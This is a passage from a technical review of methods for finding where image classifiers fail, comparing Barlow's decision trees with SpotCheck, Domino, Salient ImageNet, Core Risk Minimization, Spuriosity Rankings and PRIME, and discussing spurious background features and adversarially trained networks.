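The blindspot with a speckled background, a blue striped square and text shows why. The tree is given only pictures with squares, which leaves four conditions: the background, the blue, the stripes and the text. If each holds for half the pictures, independently of the others, the blindspot makes up one picture in 16. Three perfectly chosen questions narrow the pictures down to one in eight, and only half of those belong to the blindspot, far short of the required 80%. For a blindspot with seven attributes, only one in eight of the remaining pictures would belong to it.

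A tree with 11 levels has enough questions, but it can have up to 2,048 leaves, and a single rule can have 11 conditions. To understand such a rule, an engineer might have to study the pictures for 11 features and keep all the thresholds in mind. Singla and colleagues had limited the depth to avoid this.

Depth is also only part of the problem. If each feature matched one attribute, six questions would be enough for any of these blindspots, yet Barlow missed more than half of them with 11. It came last even on OpenImages, where a blindspot was simply "chickens" or "eagles". When Barlow missed a synthetic blindspot, on average 44% of the blindspot's pictures were in groups with too many ordinary pictures, and another 39% were in groups that mixed several blindspots.

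Plumb and colleagues blame Barlow's decision tree, in which each split compares one feature with one threshold. If the features are the axes of a graph, every split runs parallel to an axis, so separating a diagonal cluster takes many splits. They conclude that axis-aligned decision trees are "not a particularly promising hypothesis class" for this job.

They may be right, but their experiments don't separate the effect of the tree from that of the robust features it uses. They did run such a check on Domino, replacing its CLIP features with those of the inspected model, and its discovery rate on synthetic pictures rose from 0.64 to 0.80. Barlow also takes its features from an outside model, so the same replacement might have helped it, but they didn't try it.

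SpotCheck also scores only sets of images, not explanations, although Barlow was designed to produce short explanations. A method can find a cluster perfectly and still leave the engineer to work out what the images have in common.

Another possible defence of Barlow is that planted errors may differ from natural ones, which Plumb and colleagues acknowledge as an open question. They planted errors with wrong labels because gentler methods failed. For example, leaving the chosen pictures out of training produced the intended blindspots in none of 50 attempts. Natural failure modes are usually less severe. The standard model still correctly classifies most purses without a visible buckle. But this difference seems a weak excuse for Barlow's low score, because a group where the model almost always fails should be easier to find.

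Plumb and colleagues also looked for two of Barlow's ImageNet findings on PlaneSpot's two-dimensional map. For hogs, Barlow's rule was that errors rise from 33% to 68% when the "pinkish animal" feature is low, and the map also separated pink hogs from brown ones. For tiger cats, the map showed a group of mislabeled images but not Barlow's "no close-up of a face" group. Inspecting one map by eye is not enough to refute a rule, but the mislabeled group fits the suspicion that faulty labels cause some of the tiger cat errors.

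### Whether people draw the right conclusions

Johnson and colleagues studied Domino and PlaneSpot and checked whether people's hypotheses about a model's failures were correct, which Barlow's practitioner study did not do. All four researchers, including Plumb, had also worked on SpotCheck. They took a model trained on COCO, with no planted errors, and showed groups of images to 15 computer science students. For each group, a student wrote a hypothesis about where the model does worse, such as "broccoli on pizza". The researchers then gathered images that matched the description and measured the model's accuracy on them. A hypothesis counted as correct if accuracy on those images was at least 20 percentage points lower than for the class as a whole.

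Of the hypotheses that could be checked, 73% were correct with Domino's groups, 49% with PlaneSpot's, and 35% with a random selection of misclassified images. Only the difference between Domino and the random selection was statistically significant. PlaneSpot had found more of the planted blindspots in COCO than Domino, so doing well on planted errors doesn't guarantee that people will learn more from a method. Barlow's last place may therefore not show how useful it is to an engineer.

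In the study, students' hypotheses were no more accurate for groups that were easy to describe. When at least 15 of the 20 displayed images fitted a student's description, the hypothesis was correct 60% of the time, against 61% for all Domino and PlaneSpot groups. Three students saw each group, and all three gave the same explanation for only a quarter of the groups. The wrong hypotheses probably arose because these methods favour misclassified images. If a model gets 90% of "zebras with people" right and a method collects the other 10%, the group is easy to describe, but the description wrongly suggests that the model performs poorly on such images.

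Barlow has some protection against this, because a leaf contains every image on one side of the thresholds, including those the model gets right, and comes with its error rate. But that error rate is measured on the images the thresholds select. The model could have a different error rate on the purses a person would sort by eye as "purses without a buckle", so that description is still a hypothesis. Testing it would require a new set of purses, sorted by people who don't know which ones the model got wrong.

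Later tools have tried to address this problem. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (2024) cites Johnson and colleagues' warning and presents a way to collect all the examples that match a hypothesis. *GH-ESD* (2025) looks for errors that become steadily more common as images fit a description better. Evaluation with people remains limited. In the user study for *HiBug2* (2025), all four participants preferred the new tool to its predecessor on every criterion, but the study recorded only preferences.

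A newer experiment with language models tested whether descriptions of errors help people anticipate them. Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, asked 20 people when they would rely on GPT-3.5-turbo for exam questions, taught them descriptions of its strengths and weaknesses, and asked again about the same questions. Eighteen people improved, but there was no comparison group, so some of the gain may have come from seeing the questions twice. People got much worse on a few subjects. Their accuracy on questions about moral scenarios fell from 64% to 12%, apparently because they applied descriptions that didn't fit.

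## From explaining errors to finding spurious features

Barlow looks for patterns in a classifier's mistakes, so it can miss a spurious feature that causes few of them. Suppose a classifier recognizes drakes (male ducks) mostly by the water around them, and nearly every drake in the dataset is on water. The classifier will make few mistakes for Barlow to explain. Singla and Feizi (2022) raised this objection in *Salient ImageNet*, after Singla had developed Barlow at Microsoft. In the drake example, the water feature has little mutual information with the model's errors, so Barlow would probably discard it before growing a tree.

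The objection is sound but fairly narrow. If the dataset also had plenty of drakes on grass and the model missed them, the water feature would have low values for those errors, and Barlow should detect this. Barlow can expose a misleading cue only when the images include enough exceptions to it.

### Choosing features without looking at errors

Singla and Feizi kept the robust ResNet-50, trained with the same limit of 3, and the three ways of looking at a feature. They replaced the step that selects features. For each class $c$, they took the training images that the robust model assigns to that class and calculated the average value $\bar R_i(c)$ of each neural feature. They then multiplied this average by the feature's weight in the class score:

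$$\mathrm{NFI}_{c,i}=w_{c,i}\,\bar R_i(c)$$

They call the result neural feature importance. (They abbreviate it as IV, but it is unrelated to the importance value of Barlow's leaves.) Since a class score is a weighted sum of the features, these numbers add up to the average score for the class, apart from the constant $b_c$. A feature ranks high if it contributes a lot to the prediction, and errors play no part in the ranking.

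Singla and Feizi took the five most important features for each of 232 classes, which they had picked for unusually high or low accuracy across several models. Five crowd workers looked at each feature next to a description of the class and decided whether the highlighted attribute was part of the main object, a separate object or the background. A feature counted as spurious if most workers chose a separate object or the background. Of the 1,160 features, 160 were spurious, spread over 93 classes. For "space bar", "miniskirt" and "seatbelt", all five features were spurious.

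This task is easier than the one Barlow's crowd workers had, which was to describe each feature in words. They often disagreed, but people who would describe a feature differently can still agree that it isn't part of the object, such as a duck.

The count of 160 is probably too low. Spurious features were more common in fourth and fifth place than higher up, so looking past the top five would likely find more. Singla and Feizi also warn that their pictures may not reveal attributes without a clear location in the image, such as gender or race, so this method could also miss the failures that *Gender Shades* found.

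The workers had judged each feature from only five images. Singla and Feizi extended each label to the 65 images in the class (about 5%) with the highest values for that feature. To check this, workers compared heatmaps for the five images with the highest values and the five with the lowest among those 65. For 152 of the 160 spurious features (95%), most workers agreed that both sets highlighted the same attribute.

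### Adding noise to the water

A spurious feature of the robust model need not matter to the standard model that an engineer wants to deploy. To find out whether it does, Singla and Feizi added noise to the part of the image that the feature responds to:

$$x' = x+\sigma\,(z\odot m)$$

Here $z$ is random Gaussian noise, $m$ is the neural activation map (the values behind the heatmap, from 0 to 1), and $\odot$ multiplies the two pixel by pixel, so the noise is strongest where the feature responds most. The number $\sigma$ sets the overall strength of the noise, usually 0.25, which leaves the picture recognizable. If the model ignores that region, its accuracy should barely change. Singla and Feizi did not paint the region black because a model that has never seen black patches might fail on them simply because they are unfamiliar.

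The standard ResNet-50 classified 62 of the 65 drake images correctly (95.4%), and its three errors would have been far too few for Barlow to grow a useful tree on. Adding noise to the region of either spurious feature, such as the water, lowered accuracy by at least 41.5 percentage points, or 27 images. Adding it to core regions, such as the bird's head, lowered accuracy by at most 4.6 points, or three images.

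The noise test also quantified the effect in the Barlow paper's example of food on plates. The model's accuracy on plates fell by 32 points when the noise covered the food.

In 34 of the 93 classes, noise on some spurious feature reduced accuracy by at least 20 points more than noise on some core feature. Singla and Feizi illustrate 15 of these classes, and the model was more than 95% accurate on 11 of them. This is good evidence for their objection, since high accuracy evidently did not mean that the model relied on the object.

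The test is imprecise, though. Activation maps are coarse, so noise meant for the water can also land on the duck. A background may also cover a larger area than the object and so receive more noise in total. Singla and Feizi repeated the test with similar amounts of noise for each feature and found similar trends. Spillover onto the duck probably doesn't explain the drake result either, because noise aimed at the duck did little damage.

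### Extending the labels to all of ImageNet

In *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet*, Singla, Moayeri and Feizi (2022) labeled features for the remaining 768 classes in the same way. Of the 5,000 class-feature pairs, 630 were spurious, spread across 357 classes. Each pair needs its own label because the same feature can be core for one class and spurious for another. For example, one feature that seems to detect mountains is spurious for alpine ibexes, skis and marmots but core for valleys and volcanoes.

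They also extended each label further, to 260 images. Workers confirmed that the heatmaps stayed on one attribute for 96.5% of core pairs but only 86.8% of spurious pairs. Some maps of spurious features also covered much of the object. Singla, Moayeri and Feizi therefore stopped using those maps in their noise test. Instead, they combined the maps of an image's core features, enlarged the result to cover more of the object, and treated everything else as non-core.

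Core accuracy is then a model's accuracy with noise outside the core region, and spurious accuracy is its accuracy with noise on the core region. A model that relies on the object should have a high core accuracy and a low spurious accuracy. But a model that tolerates noise well will lose little in either case, so its two accuracies will be close together even if it does look at the object. To correct for this, they divide the gap by the largest gap possible for a model with the same average accuracy $\bar a$ over the two tests:

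$$\mathrm{RCS}=\frac{\mathrm{acc}_{\text{core}}-\mathrm{acc}_{\text{spurious}}}{2\min(\bar a,\,1-\bar a)}$$

This measure is called relative core sensitivity. Across 42 models, it averaged 0.41 for convolutional networks such as ResNets and 0.23 for vision transformers, a newer design that divides the image into patches. The lowest scores, around 0.13, came from transformer versions of CLIP that matched images to class names without further training on ImageNet.

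The maps also made it possible to train a model to rely less on its surroundings. Core Risk Minimization adds noise outside the core region $c$ during training and asks the model for the right class anyway:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,c,y)}\,\mathbb{E}_{z}\Big[\ell\big(f_\theta(x+z\odot(1-c)),\,y\big)\Big]$$

Singla, Moayeri and Feizi left the noise out of randomly chosen batches, because adding it to every batch lowered the model's accuracy on clean images. They also penalized the model when small changes outside the core region strongly affected its loss. A ResNet-50 trained this way reached a core accuracy of 63.9%, compared with 52.0% under ordinary training, and its accuracy on clean images rose slightly, from 74.4% to 75.0%.

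The 12-point gain probably overstates the improvement, because the test uses the same kind of noise as the training. A model could do better on this test by learning to tolerate noisy backgrounds and still misclassify a clean photograph of a duck on a lawn.

Removing every spurious cue would not necessarily be an improvement. A flame is useful evidence of a matchstick when it is so bright that the matchstick is hardly visible. To see how often such cues help, Singla, Moayeri and Feizi compared feature values between the robust model's correct predictions and its false alarms for each class. In 84 classes, false alarms had higher values for spurious features and lower values for core features than correct predictions did, as expected if the spurious cue had caused the error. In 17 classes the pattern was reversed, and the spurious features helped. Barlow's puzzling rule for Rhodesian ridgebacks,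 that false alarms are more common when the collar feature is low, looks more like those 17 classes.

### Sorting images by their surroundings

*Spuriosity Rankings* (2022), which Feizi's group revised in 2023 and presented at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, uses the same labels more simply. It scores each image by how strongly the image activates the spurious features of its class. A drake on open water would score high and a drake on a lawn low. The difference in a model's accuracy between the highest- and lowest-scoring images of a class measures how much the model depends on those cues. The test needs no added noise because the low-scoring photographs already show the object without those cues.

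Even the best of 89 ImageNet models did worse on images with weak spurious cues. This drop varied much more from class to class than from model to model, which suggests that the training data matter more than the choice of network.

The ranking also helps in repairing the model. Retraining only the network's last layer on the low-scoring images of each class narrows the gap with little loss of overall accuracy. Retraining on misclassified images instead worked less well. This matters for Barlow, which starts from errors, because it suggests that images without the spurious cue are more useful for retraining than images the model gets wrong.

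The robust network can be reused on a new dataset without retraining, by fitting only a new linear layer on top of its features. The layer's weights then indicate which features matter for each new class. People still have to judge which of those features are spurious.

Later papers tried to remove this human step. *Spuriosity Rankings for Free* (2023) ranks images with an object detector that can look for things named in words, so it needs neither the robust features nor the crowd workers. *Sebra* (2025) criticizes the earlier rankings for depending on human supervision or auxiliary models, and bases its own ranking on the order in which a network learns the images.

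### Do robust models rely on spurious features themselves?

Barlow and most of this later work use features from an adversarially trained network, and the papers seem inconsistent on whether such networks depend more or less on spurious cues. Singla, Moayeri and Feizi found that adversarial training lowered the relative core sensitivity of ResNets from 0.44 to 0.38. *Spuriosity Rankings* describes adversarially trained models as the least biased in its introduction.

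However, in the model comparison and two appendices of *Spuriosity Rankings*, adversarially trained models are the least robust to spurious cues. The sentence in the introduction looks like a mistake, and the two papers appear to agree. Their agreement strengthens the finding somewhat because one used artificial noise and the other used unaltered photographs. An adversarially trained network might react oddly to noise for reasons unrelated to backgrounds, and *Spuriosity Rankings* itself criticizes the noise test.

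The average of 0.38 covers robust ResNets trained with two different limits. The two trained with a limit of 1 average 0.45, about the same as ordinary ResNets, while the two trained with Barlow's limit of 3 average only 0.31.

The papers differ on CLIP. Its transformer versions came last in the noise test, but in *Spuriosity Rankings* the adversarially trained models did worst. This may be because the papers used different measures, since being robust to noise is different from being robust to an unusual background.

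Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi, in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* (2022), explain why adversarial training could have this effect. They analyze a linear model that predicts a number from core features and from spurious features correlated with them. If an adversary may change the input by up to $\epsilon$, the model's expected loss is

$$L(\theta)=\sigma_\theta^2+2\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{\pi}}\;\epsilon\,\|\theta\|_q\,\sigma_\theta+\epsilon^2\|\theta\|_q^2$$

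where $\theta$ holds the model's weights and $\sigma_\theta$ is its typical error on unaltered data. The adversary makes large weights costly, and the type of attack determines how their size $\|\theta\|_q$ is measured. For the $l_2$ attacks used to train Barlow's network, it is the square root of the sum of the squared weights.

Suppose a core feature and a spurious feature always have the same value. A model with weight 1 on the core feature and 0 on the other makes the same predictions as a model with weight ½ on each. But the $l_2$ norm of the weights is 1 in the first model and only about 0.71 in the second, so training against an $l_2$ adversary favors the model that uses both features, because the adversary must divide its budget between them. Under an $l_\infty$ attack, which can change every input by up to $\epsilon$, the sum of the weights matters instead. That sum is 1 for both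 models, so the advantage disappears unless the spurious feature has a larger scale than the core one.

Moayeri and colleagues then tested 20 adversarially trained ResNets, ten trained with $l_2$ attacks and ten with $l_\infty$ attacks. One benchmark pastes objects onto new backgrounds, taken either from the same class or from a random one. Nine of the ten $l_2$ models lost more accuracy from the random backgrounds than ordinary ResNets did, but only five of the ten $l_\infty$ models did. The ResNet-50 with an $l_2$ limit of 5 lost 18.9% of its accuracy, compared with 9.7% for the ordinary one. The adversarially trained models also did worse than their lower ImageNet accuracy would predict on ObjectNet, a collection of household objects photographed in people's homes in unusual positions. Blur and similar image damage, which leave the link between object and background intact, caused no such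 extra loss.

None of this contradicts the earlier argument that robust models use features people can recognize. Water is as easy to recognize as a duck.

For Barlow, a network that depends on water may even be a good source of features, because it must be able to detect water. The problem is greater for Salient ImageNet, which selects features by their importance to the robust network. Its 630 spurious pairs reflect what that network uses, and a standard model may depend much less on some of them and also use cues that are not among them. Any claim about another model therefore requires the noise test and the accuracy gap.

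### Starting from words

Barlow finds a group of errors, which a person then has to name. *PRIME* (Rezaei, Saberi and colleagues, 2024), also from Feizi's group, reverses this order and does not use robust features. A ready-made tagging model first lists what each image contains, such as "grass", "black" or "branch". PRIME then tries every combination of up to a few tags within a class and keeps those where the inspected model's accuracy falls by a chosen amount. It rejects a combination if dropping any one tag leaves a group that is almost as difficult.

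In one example, a model classified 86.23% of ape images correctly but only 41.88% of those tagged "hang", "black" and "branch". On images not used in the search, accuracy with all three tags was 41.18%. It was about 55% with any two of them and about 70% with one. Barlow scores features one at a time, so it could miss a combination like this.

Rezaei and colleagues report that PRIME's descriptions fit their images better than Domino's, based on similarity scores from models like CLIP, not human ratings. They neither test nor cite Barlow. PRIME has a similar limitation, since it can describe failures only with tags that its tagging model knows. Tags can also be ambiguous. For example, "white" might refer to the fox or to something behind it.

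*GH-ESD*, from a team at Apple, deals with object detectors, which have to locate each object as well as name it. A list of tags often can't express a detector's errors, such as those that occur when one object partly hides another. GH-ESD instead has a language model propose whole descriptions of possible failures, and a vision-language model then scores how well each region of an image fits them. To test it, the team built a benchmark of more than 12,000 images and 42 kinds of failure, which three researchers defined. On the detection part, GH-ESD's precision among its ten top-ranked results was 0.73, compared with 0.63 for the closest competitor. The team compared GH-ESD with methods including Domino and HiBug2, but not with Barlow.
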